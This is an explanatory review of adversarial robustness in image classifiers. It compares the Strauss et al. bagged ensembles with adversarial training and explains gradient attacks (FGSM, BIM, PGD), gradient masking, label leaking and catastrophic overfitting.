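# Clean accuracy and robustness of a single adversarially trained network compared with bagged ensembles

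## Clean accuracy, gradient attacks, adversarial training and bagging

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural networks do this very accurately on ordinary images, but an attacker can make most of them misclassify an image by changing each pixel by a small, well-chosen amount, often without any visible difference. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. Adversarial training, a widely used defense, adds them to the training data. Bagging, an older method, trains several classifiers on different random samples of the data and combines their answers. It was not developed as a defense against attacks.

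### The classifier and its loss

A network takes an image x as a list of pixel values, assigns a probability to each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower a loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network does on image x when the true class is y. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write as −log p(y | x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

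In training, backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which are then moved slightly against it. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), with the weights held fixed. This gradient has one entry for every pixel value, and changing a value slightly in the direction of its entry's sign (up if positive, down if negative) would increase the loss. An attacker who has the weights can therefore find the direction in which to change every pixel value by computing a single gradient.

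Most of the early experiments use two small image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixel values per image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and frogs, with 3,072 values per image.

### What the accuracy figures measure

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, so a test of robustness has to fix a perturbation budget, ε. Under the most common rule, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 is roughly eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Budgets on MNIST are much larger, often 0.2 or 0.3, because its pixels are close to pure black or pure white and people can still read the digits after changes of that size. Carlini, Athalye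 and colleagues (2019) concede in their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that the per-pixel rule is a poor match for real attackers. They defend it as a minimum, because a classifier that fails under this rule will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation within the budget, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack is the share still labelled correctly after one named attack with stated settings.

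Experiments report accuracy under attack, which is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Proving that an image is robust requires showing that no perturbation within the budget is harmful, which Doldo and colleagues describe as computationally intractable in general. An attack searches only a tiny part of that space. It proves that an image is not robust if it finds a perturbation that changes the label, but if it finds none, the image may still not be robust because the search may have been poor. A weak attack can therefore make a classifier look more robust than it is.

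Running several attacks tightens the bound, provided the evaluator combines them image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on a different half of the test images. Reporting the worse of the two figures gives 50% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both attacks on every image would reduce accuracy to zero. For this reason, Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends taking the worst result for each image before averaging.

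### FGSM, BIM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget. The formula comes from treating the loss as linear in the image near x. Under that approximation, a perturbation η changes the loss by the sum, over all pixels, of each entry of η times the matching gradient entry. Within the budget, this sum is largest when each entry of η is +ε or −ε, matching the sign of the gradient, and the loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Invisible changes can do so much harm because each pixel contributes very little, but hundreds or thousands of them all increase the loss. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow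 and colleagues made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed test images.

Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient at x may be a bad guide to the loss at a distance of ε. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM was meant to demonstrate how nearly linear networks are, not to be a strong test of robustness.

Kurakin and colleagues proposed the basic iterative method, BIM, which replaces the single long step with n shorter ones of size α and computes a fresh gradient before each:

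x₀ = x

xᵢ = clip(xᵢ₋₁ + α·sign(∇J(θ, xᵢ₋₁, y))), for i = 1, …, n

BIM takes the gradient with respect to xᵢ₋₁, the image after the previous step. It clips each pixel separately. If a pixel is more than ε from its original value, clipping moves it back to the edge of the budget, and if it is outside the valid range from 0 to 1, clipping returns it to 0 or 1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Kurakin and colleagues found BIM more damaging than FGSM at every budget below 48 on the scale from 0 to 255.

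FGSM and BIM can change the same pixel by different amounts. If a pixel has the value 0.50, the budget is 0.2 and the gradient there is positive, FGSM sets the pixel to 0.70, whether the gradient is 3 or 0.0003. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2017) used BIM on MNIST with α = 0.025 and n = 8. With these settings, if the gradient stays positive for five steps, the pixel climbs by 0.025 each time to 0.625. By then the other pixels have changed too, so the gradient at this one may turn negative, in which case the sixth step takes it back to 0.600. If the last two gradients are positive, the pixel ends at 0.650.

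Eight steps of 0.025 add up to exactly 0.2, the full budget, so clipping is never needed with these settings. A pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, and a single reversal leaves it a quarter of the distance short. With α = 0.05, four positive steps would take the pixel from 0.50 to 0.70, and a fifth would take it to 0.75 before clipping returned it to 0.70.

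*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the name projected gradient descent (PGD) for the same iteration started from a random point within the budget. Carlini and colleagues call BIM and PGD nearly identical apart from this random start, though Doldo and colleagues also apply the name PGD to runs that start from the unperturbed image. The random start lets an evaluator attack the same image many times from different points and keep the worst result.

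The number of steps an attack needs depends on the classifier. On an undefended ImageNet network, meaning one trained on ordinary data with no measure against attack, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three PGD steps to change the label. On networks with a good defence, the attack took thousands of steps to succeed on some images. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to double the number of steps and check that the attack does not succeed more often. An attack that passes this check has converged. Sometimes the attack enters a cycle. A pixel at the edge of its budget may step inward, step back out and repeat, and once the whole image returns to an earlier position, a PGD run with a fixed step size can only repeat the same sequence. Even a converged attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a different attack might succeed on more images.

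Mądry and colleagues measured how much the choice of attack matters on two adversarially trained networks, one for MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and one for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03).

| Attack on the same trained network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run (40 steps; 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
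| PGD, longer run (100 steps from 20 random starts; 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The networks are the same in every row. On CIFAR-10, an evaluation that stopped at FGSM would have overstated robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on clean and perturbed images together by minimising a weighted sum of two losses:

J_AT(θ, x, y) = ρ·J(θ, x, y) + (1 − ρ)·J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

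The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and the second is the loss on its FGSM version, with the true label y unchanged. They set the weight ρ to one half and did not explore other values because that worked well enough. For each batch, training computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, builds the perturbed copies, and then updates the network's weights on both the clean and perturbed images. Because each update changes the network's weights, the perturbations for the next batch must be computed with the new ones.

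On MNIST, adversarial training cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random noise of the same size, adding or subtracting ε at each pixel, still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, because random changes mostly cancel out, whereas FGSM's changes add up. In their first experiment, the error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy.

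Mądry and colleagues put the aim in a more general form:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low. The formula has no separate term for clean images, but δ = 0 is within the budget, so the worst-case loss on an image is at least its clean loss. If training brought the inner maximum close to zero for some image, no permitted perturbation could change the network's prediction for that image.

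In practice no one can compute the inner maximum exactly, and methods of adversarial training differ mainly in how they approximate it. One-step adversarial training uses FGSM. Multi-step adversarial training uses an iterative attack; Mądry and colleagues ran seven steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 before every weight update, which makes training take several times as much computation. They also trained only on perturbed images, whereas the original method mixes clean and perturbed images, as *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) notes. Two networks described as "adversarially trained" may therefore have been trained on quite different data.

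### Bagging

An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called members, that make a joint prediction. Combining members helps only if they differ. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, obtained different members from a single training set by resampling it. For a set of m examples, each member gets its own sample of m draws with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. The chance that a given example is missed in one draw is 1 − 1/m, and the chance that it is missed in all m draws is (1 − 1/m)ᵐ, which is close to 1/e, or 0.368, for large m. Each sample therefore contains about 63.2% of the distinct examples. For MNIST, that is about 37,900 of the 60,000 digits, and the rest of the sample is repeats.

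Each member trains independently on its own sample. To classify an image, Strauss and colleagues average the members' probabilities for each class and choose the class with the highest average. This differs slightly from voting. Suppose three members give the digit 4 probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and give the digit 9 the remainder. Two of the three favour 9, but the averages are 0.57 for 4 and 0.43 for 9, so the ensemble classifies the image as a 4. Breiman, who mainly used voting, also tried averaging on his classification problems and found nearly identical error rates.

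Bagging trains its members only on unperturbed images, and each member alone is about as easy to fool as any other undefended network. Adversarial training, by contrast, uses extra computation to train on the kind of image that FGSM produces. Yet Strauss and colleagues reported that a bagged ensemble of ten ordinary networks was more accurate than one adversarially trained network, both on clean images and under FGSM and BIM attacks.

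## The 2017 comparison of bagged ensembles with one adversarially trained network

Strauss and colleagues wanted a defence that would not reduce clean accuracy. Most reasonably successful defences at the time did reduce it, and the researchers doubted that such defences were practical for applications that need the highest possible accuracy. Ensembles were already a standard way to raise accuracy, so the researchers tried one as the sole defence. They expected it to help because an attack that misleads one network may not mislead another trained for the same task.

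### Networks, ensembles and attacks

The networks were small. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a layer of 128 units, and it trained for 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. The CIFAR-10 network had six convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units, and it trained for 25 epochs. It labelled about 80% of clean test images correctly, and Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that other published networks did considerably better.

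Strauss and colleagues built four kinds of ensemble, each with ten members. In the simplest, the members differed only in their random initial weights, and in the second, their architectures also varied slightly. The third used bagging, and the fourth added a little Gaussian noise to the training images. The noise ensemble resisted the attacks best, but it labelled only 76.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 84.2% for bagging. They told a reviewer that they considered bagging the better method because real systems mostly receive unperturbed images.

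They made that choice after seeing how all four ensembles performed on the test images, which can make the chosen ensemble look better than it is. Any such bias matters little here, because the ensemble that relied on random initial weights alone also beat the adversarially trained network on every measure.

The attacker in these experiments knew every weight of every network. FGSM had a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. BIM had smaller budgets of 0.2 and 0.02, and took eight steps, each one-eighth of the budget. Against an ensemble, both attacks used the average of the ten members' gradients. The adversarially trained network was trained with the loss of Goodfellow and colleagues, which weighted each clean image and its FGSM version equally.

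The table gives the percentage of each dataset's 10,000 test images that each system labelled correctly. The figures for undefended networks are averages over ten networks trained separately from random initial weights.

| System | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM (ε = 0.3) | MNIST, BIM (ε = 0.2) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM (ε = 0.03) | CIFAR-10, BIM (ε = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One undefended network | 99.12 | 37.91 | 9.06 | 79.84 | 17.78 | 11.92 |
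| One adversarially trained network | 99.02 | 35.86 | 54.20 | 77.12 | 17.78 | 31.07 |
| Bagged ensemble of ten | 99.27 | 57.16 | 92.33 | 84.15 | 35.71 | 71.66 |
| Bagging plus adversarial training | 99.27 | 87.03 | 98.40 | 83.20 | 50.10 | 70.17 |

The bagged ensemble beats the single adversarially trained network in all six columns. The margin ranges from a quarter of a percentage point on clean MNIST digits to about 40 points under BIM on CIFAR-10.

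### The gap in clean accuracy

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble is 7.0 points more accurate than the adversarially trained network. The undefended network scored 79.84%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, to 77.12%, while the ensemble raised it by 4.3 points, to 84.15%. More than half of the ensemble's lead therefore comes from its own gain over the undefended network, and the rest comes from the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

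The 4.3-point gain is a 6.0-point gain from combining the networks minus a 1.7-point loss from training each one on only part of the training set. On their own, the bagged members averaged 78.15%. The ensemble whose members all trained on the full set scored slightly higher than the bagged one, at 84.48%, so the gain in clean accuracy came from combining ten networks and not from resampling the data.

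The CIFAR-10 differences are too large to explain by the random choice of test images. With accuracy near 77%, testing on a new set of 10,000 images would typically change the number of correct answers by about 42, whereas adversarial training lowered it by 272. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Two networks with the same design and data can differ by a fraction of a point because they start from different weights, and Strauss and colleagues report no spread for any figure. They also do not state whether the adversarial training row is for one network or an average over several.

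On MNIST, the undefended network misclassified an average of 88 digits in 10,000 and the adversarially trained network 98, a difference of 0.1 point in clean accuracy. Sampling alone would typically move each count by nine or ten, so this difference is no evidence that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. In Goodfellow and colleagues' first experiment, clean accuracy on MNIST had risen by 0.1 point. The bagged ensemble misclassified 73 digits, 25 fewer than the adversarially trained network. That difference is more likely to be real, but every system scored above 99%, so MNIST leaves little room for any method to show a gain or a loss.

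### The adversarially trained network

In this experiment, adversarial training on FGSM images did not help against FGSM, the attack it should help against most. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network and the undefended network both scored 17.78% under FGSM. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network scored two points lower than the undefended one. Goodfellow and colleagues had sharply reduced the error under FGSM when they used the same loss on MNIST.

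Yet training had clearly changed the network, because its accuracy under BIM rose from 9% to 54% on MNIST and from 12% to 31% on CIFAR-10. This is the reverse of how one-step training usually fails. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a network can learn to make one-step attacks weak while stronger perturbations still exist. That failure would produce high accuracy under FGSM and low accuracy under BIM.

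The exact match on CIFAR-10 is odd. Even if two networks were equally accurate under attack, their counts of correctly classified images would usually differ by a few dozen by chance, and one of these two figures is an average over ten networks. A copying error is possible, but it would not explain the MNIST figures, which differ from each other and also show no benefit from adversarial training.

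A more likely explanation is that the training budget, the ε in the loss, was well below the test budget. Strauss and colleagues do not state its value. If it was 0.1 on MNIST, for example, the FGSM test, which moves nearly every pixel by 0.3, made changes three times as large as any in training. The BIM test moves no pixel by more than 0.2, so a network trained on small perturbations could plausibly resist the BIM images and still fail on the FGSM ones.

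If training instead used the full test budget, the result needs another explanation, such as too few epochs or a coding mistake. By contrast, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), a study of ensembles on CIFAR-10, states its training budget, which was drawn uniformly between 0.01 and 0.05.

The noise experiments give another reason to suspect that this adversarial training was weak. Besides the noise ensemble, Strauss and colleagues report the average accuracy of its individual members, each an ordinary network trained on noisy images:

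| One network | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, BIM | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Gaussian noise | 55.87 | 54.29 | 71.60 | 29.66 | 30.76 |
| Adversarially trained | 35.86 | 54.20 | 77.12 | 17.78 | 31.07 |

Training on random noise worked as well as adversarial training against BIM and much better against FGSM, but it reduced clean accuracy far more on CIFAR-10. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on random noise gave almost no protection against FGSM on MNIST. If adversarial training does no better than random noise against the attack it trains on, it is probably not a good example of the method.

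Defensive distillation, the third defence in the comparison, also did badly. It trains a second network on the smoothed output probabilities of a first. The distilled network labelled 8.0% of MNIST digits correctly under FGSM, compared with 37.9% for a network with no defence, and it lost 8.4 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Strauss and colleagues took the main setting for each rival defence from earlier work (equal weighting of the two losses for adversarial training, and the degree of smoothing for distillation). They do not describe any search for better settings.

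The 2.7-point loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret without the perturbation size used in training. It may have come from training against perturbations of 0.03 or against much smaller ones. If the training perturbations were small, larger ones would probably have improved accuracy under FGSM and reduced clean accuracy further. The ensemble's lead would then have grown on clean images and shrunk or perhaps disappeared under attack.

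Results from the same year are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was about 3 points more accurate than the bagged ensemble on clean images and about 20 points more accurate under FGSM with a budget slightly above 0.03. That network was much larger than the ones compared here, so the training method alone cannot account for the difference. Still, the adversarially trained network in the table performed far below the best that a single adversarially trained network could do in 2017.

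### Adversarial training combined with bagging

The last row of the main table is for a bagged ensemble with adversarial training. Comparing it with the bagged ensemble without adversarial training isolates the effect of that training, because both ensembles have ten networks. The next table gives the change in percentage points when adversarial training is added to one network and to a bagged ensemble.

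| Change due to adversarial training | Clean | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one network | −0.10 | −2.05 | +45.14 |
| MNIST, bagged ensemble | 0.00 | +29.87 | +6.07 |
| CIFAR-10, one network | −2.72 | 0.00 | +19.15 |
| CIFAR-10, bagged ensemble | −0.95 | +14.39 | −1.49 |

Adversarial training lowered the ensemble's clean accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and not at all on MNIST. The combined system's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.20%, still 3.4 points higher than that of one undefended network. It was also the most accurate of the four systems under attack in three of the four tests, and in the fourth it trailed plain bagging by 1.5 points. The main result compares two systems that differ in both the number of networks and the training method. When the number is held at ten, adversarial training looks like a useful addition with little loss of clean accuracy.

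Under FGSM, adversarial training did not help a single network, but it raised the MNIST ensemble's accuracy from 57% to 87%. Strauss and colleagues do not explain this difference or report how the adversarially trained members performed individually. These members may differ more than ordinary ones in which changes cause errors, so that a perturbation built from their average gradient is effective against few of them. The single network and the ensemble may also have had different training budgets, but neither budget appears in the paper.

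*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, a later study, supports the general finding that ensembles and adversarial training can work together. It mainly proposes a way to make the members of an ensemble differ more. Adding adversarial training further improved accuracy under attack, so the paper describes the two methods as complementary.

### Different budgets and different numbers of networks

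The FGSM and BIM scores in each row are not directly comparable because BIM's perturbation budget is only two-thirds of FGSM's. BIM does more damage to an undefended network despite its smaller budget, so it must be the stronger attack there. The bagged ensemble, however, scores 35.7% on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and 71.7% under BIM. The table doesn't show how much of this difference comes from the smaller budget and how much from any difficulty BIM has with averaged networks.

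Both attacks give upper bounds on robust accuracy at ε = 0.03, because a perturbation of at most 0.02 is also within that budget. The lower figure for each model is the tighter bound, so robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 11.9% for the undefended network, 17.8% for the adversarially trained one, 35.7% for the bagged ensemble and 50.1% for the combination. These bounds are in the same order as the headline result, but the true values may not be, because a stronger attack could lower the ensemble's figure to near zero and leave the adversarially trained network's almost unchanged.

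Only the BIM results apply at the smaller budget, and the main table omits the ensemble's lowest BIM accuracy. When Strauss and colleagues aimed BIM at a single member of the bagged ensemble, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 70.7% on MNIST and 56.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.3% and 71.7% in the table. This reduced its lead over the adversarially trained network from 38 to 16 percentage points on MNIST and from 41 to 25 on CIFAR-10.

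The comparison also sets ten networks against one, so the ensemble has ten times as many weights to store and needs ten times as much computation for every prediction. A single adversarially trained network takes no more computation to run than an undefended one. Making the FGSM images and learning from them multiplies the computation for training by perhaps two or three, while training the ensemble multiplies it by ten. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles need more computation and memory, but they did not test one adversarially trained network with ten times the weights, which would have shown how much of the ensemble's lead came from its size.

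### The reviews and a related experiment

Strauss and colleagues submitted the paper to ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The version the reviewers first read did not compare ensembles with adversarial training. Two of the three reviewers objected that it did not compare ensembles with any other defence, and the revision of 18 December 2017 added the table with adversarial training and distillation. One of the two then raised the score slightly. The final ratings were 7, 5 and 4, and the reviewer who gave the 5 advised against acceptance. The summary review was also negative, on the grounds that the paper added little to existing work, used only two small datasets and had shortcomings in its experimental setup.

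The most important objection to the BIM columns came from the reviewer who gave the 4. The reviewer suggested running more than eight steps, because eight might be too few to fool most members of an ensemble and the high scores could therefore reflect an unfinished attack. Strauss and colleagues replied that more steps would make the attack somewhat stronger but require much more computation, and that clipping might keep the extra steps from having a major effect.

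The clipping argument is weak for the chosen settings, because any pixel whose gradient changes sign does not reach the edge of the perturbation budget, and extra steps could still move it further. The published exchange does not include results from a longer run.

Strauss and colleagues also made their conclusion more cautious in the revision. They first concluded that ensembles make classifiers considerably more robust against adversarial attacks, then limited this to "certain adversarial attacks". In both versions, they acknowledge that they tested only simple attack scenarios, but expect that ensembles may help against other attacks too.

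*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018), by another group, reported a similar ranking against transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes a perturbation for one model and uses it against another. An ensemble gave a nearly perfect defence at low budgets. At high budgets it was still significantly more robust than a single network trained with Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training, which uses perturbations made for other networks. This does not replicate the 2017 result, because a transfer attacker does not follow the gradients of the ensemble itself, whereas the attacker in the 2017 experiments had access to all ten members.

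## Why training on one-step attacks gives weak robustness

One-step adversarial training builds its training images from the network's own gradient. If that gradient stops pointing towards harmful perturbations, the training images become easy and the training loss falls, even though the network has not become robust. This often happened in experiments on large images and on CIFAR-10.

### Two solutions to the same objective

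One-step training replaces the worst perturbation in the budget with the output of FGSM, so it minimises the average of

J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The weights θ appear twice in this expression. They determine the loss on the perturbed image, and they also determine the gradient that produces the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues showed that, for a sufficiently flexible network, the objective therefore has at least two very different solutions. Write x′ for the FGSM image. In the robust solution,

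J(θ, x′, y) ≈ max J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

so no perturbation δ within the budget does any harm. In the other solution, which they call degenerate,

J(θ, x′, y) ≪ max J(θ, x + δ, y)

Here FGSM images have a low loss, but other images within the budget have a high one.

A one-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is 0.02 at the pixel's original value, 0.03 after the pixel moves up by ε, and 4 after it moves down by ε. If the loss slopes slightly upward at the original value, FGSM moves the pixel up, so training uses the loss of 0.03 and never the loss of 4. In a real network, the loss surface can bend sharply near the image, which makes the gradient there a poor guide to the loss farther out. Harmful perturbations still exist, but the gradient no longer points to them, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

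Masking weakens the FGSM perturbations computed from a network, whereas a network that had only overfitted to FGSM images would resist perturbations that still fooled other networks. Tramèr and colleagues found that the perturbations did become weaker. An undefended Inception v4 network misclassified 39.2% of images perturbed for an undefended Inception v3 network, but only 31.1% of images perturbed for an adversarially trained one.

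### Measurements on Inception v3

The adversarially trained Inception v3 came from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). It was trained on ImageNet, with one-step perturbations of up to 16/256 in half of each batch. The perturbations came from Step-LL, a close variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Both methods use a single gradient, so the argument about degenerate solutions applies to both.

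Tramèr and colleagues compared this network with an undefended Inception v3. All the error rates below are for perturbations of 16/256.

| Measurement | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Loss reached by one step, as a share of the loss reached by an iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size (norm) of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
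| Error under its own one-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under one-step perturbations made for Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Error under a random step followed by one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Error under two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

After adversarial training, the cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step attacks was almost 0, which means they changed the image in nearly unrelated directions. A similarity of 1 would mean they changed it in the same direction. The gradient grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss surface was steeper than before, though its slope was less informative. The low similarity therefore can't be explained by the loss becoming flat around each image, which would have left no clear direction to follow.

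The error rates show the same problem without any measurement of the surface. An attacker who has a network's weights should do more damage than one who must use perturbations computed on another network. That was true of the undefended Inception v3, which had an error rate of 69.6% under the first kind of attack and 43.8% under the second. For the adversarially trained network the order reversed, and perturbations computed on Inception v4 caused a higher error rate (36.3%) than those computed from its own gradient (26.6%).

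Tramèr and colleagues also designed an attack to get past the bent region. It moves every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then computes the gradient at the new position and uses the other half for a sign step. This attack needs one gradient and the same total budget as the ordinary one-step attack, but it raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. It also caused more errors on this network than two gradient steps did, though on a second adversarially trained architecture, Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps did slightly better (41.6% against 37.5%).

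Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some perturbations from other networks with fixed weights, so training cannot weaken those perturbations by changing the gradient of the network being trained. For Inception v3, the highest error under a set of transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, while clean error rose from 22.0% to 23.6% or 24.2%, depending on which other networks supplied the perturbations. The remedy did little against an attacker with access to the weights, because iterative and random-start attacks caused about as many errors as before.

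### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had already found that one-step training can make a network more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. When they trained an Inception v3 network on FGSM images and tested it with FGSM at a budget of 8/255, it labelled 88.7% of the perturbed images correctly, but only 76.6% of the clean ones.

They attributed this effect, which they named label leaking, to FGSM's use of the true label y to compute its gradient. A single sign step is a simple, predictable change, so the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with Step-LL, which does not use the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on perturbed ones. The effect also disappeared under iterative attacks, whose output is more varied. They recommended that evaluators replace the true label in FGSM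 with the class the network predicts.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) questions this account because it reports label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels. It suggests that the shape of the loss surface is the cause. Over a range of small perturbation sizes, gradients at clean and perturbed images were slightly negatively correlated. A step along the gradient at the clean image can then lower the loss, which raises accuracy without passing any information about the label into the image. Both mechanisms could operate in the same network, and under either one, high accuracy against FGSM is not evidence of robustness.

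Removing the true label stopped the leak but did not make the Inception network robust. After Step-LL training, the network labelled 74.5% of images correctly under a single Step-LL step of 8/255. Under the iterative version of that attack it scored 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network. Under BIM it scored 23.5%, slightly below the undefended network's 26.4%.

### One-step and multi-step training on CIFAR-10

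Mądry and colleagues separated the effect of the training attack from that of the architecture. They trained two networks, one ten times wider than the other, separately on clean images, FGSM images and seven-step PGD images. The table gives accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a budget of 8/255 for every attack. The column for FGSM with a random start uses the attack of Tramèr and colleagues.

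| Network and training images | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, random start | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

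An evaluator who ran only FGSM would rank the two FGSM-trained networks far above the others. But under PGD they misclassified every test image, doing worse than the undefended networks. Their accuracy under FGSM was also higher than their clean accuracy, as happens with label leaking. FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by about five points at both widths. Training on PGD images lowered it more, especially in the narrow network, but those networks were still 43.7% and 45.8% accurate under the 20-step attack.

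A random start revealed masking in the Inception network but not in the CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy stayed at 90.4% and 95.0%. The masking on CIFAR-10 evidently extended further than one small random step. Transferred perturbations did reveal it. The wide FGSM-trained network scored 95.1% under its own FGSM attack but only 53.7% on FGSM images made for a wide undefended network. As is normal, the wide PGD-trained network did worse under its own FGSM attack (56.1%) than on the transferred images (85.6%).

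PGD computes a new gradient at each step, so a misleading gradient at the starting point need not determine where it ends. Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD gets to the worst case by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were very similar. There could still be rare perturbations with a much higher loss that PGD does not find. Apart from those, training on PGD images is close to training on the worst case, which makes a degenerate solution much less likely.

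They also found that whether FGSM training fails depends on the perturbation budget ε. When ε is small, the loss is often nearly linear over that distance, so FGSM finds perturbations close to those of PGD and can be a reasonable attack to train against.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can develop partway through one-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tracked FGSM training across epochs and found that the network often became fairly robust at first. Then, within a couple of epochs, its accuracy under PGD fell to zero, even on the training images, while its accuracy under FGSM remained high. They called this catastrophic overfitting.

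Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show that small changes to the training attack cause or prevent it. They used a budget of 8/255 and tested with a PGD attack of 50 steps and ten random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% |
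| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues attribute the pattern to how varied the training images are. FGSM from a clean image changes each pixel by +ε, −ε or, where the gradient is zero, not at all. The network therefore never trains on intermediate changes, and when Wong and colleagues attacked collapsed networks with PGD, many of the harmful changes were intermediate. Starting from a random point anywhere in the budget adds intermediate changes to the training images. A step of 16/255 removes them again because it is twice the budget, so it moves every pixel to or past the edge of the allowed range, wherever the pixel started, and clipping then puts it exactly on the edge.

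High accuracy under PGD could also result from masking, so they checked two small MNIST networks by exact verification, which proves for each image whether any harmful perturbation exists. At a budget of 0.1, the network trained with random-start FGSM was provably robust on 96.8% of the test digits, and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%. One-step training can therefore make networks of that size about as robust as PGD training does.

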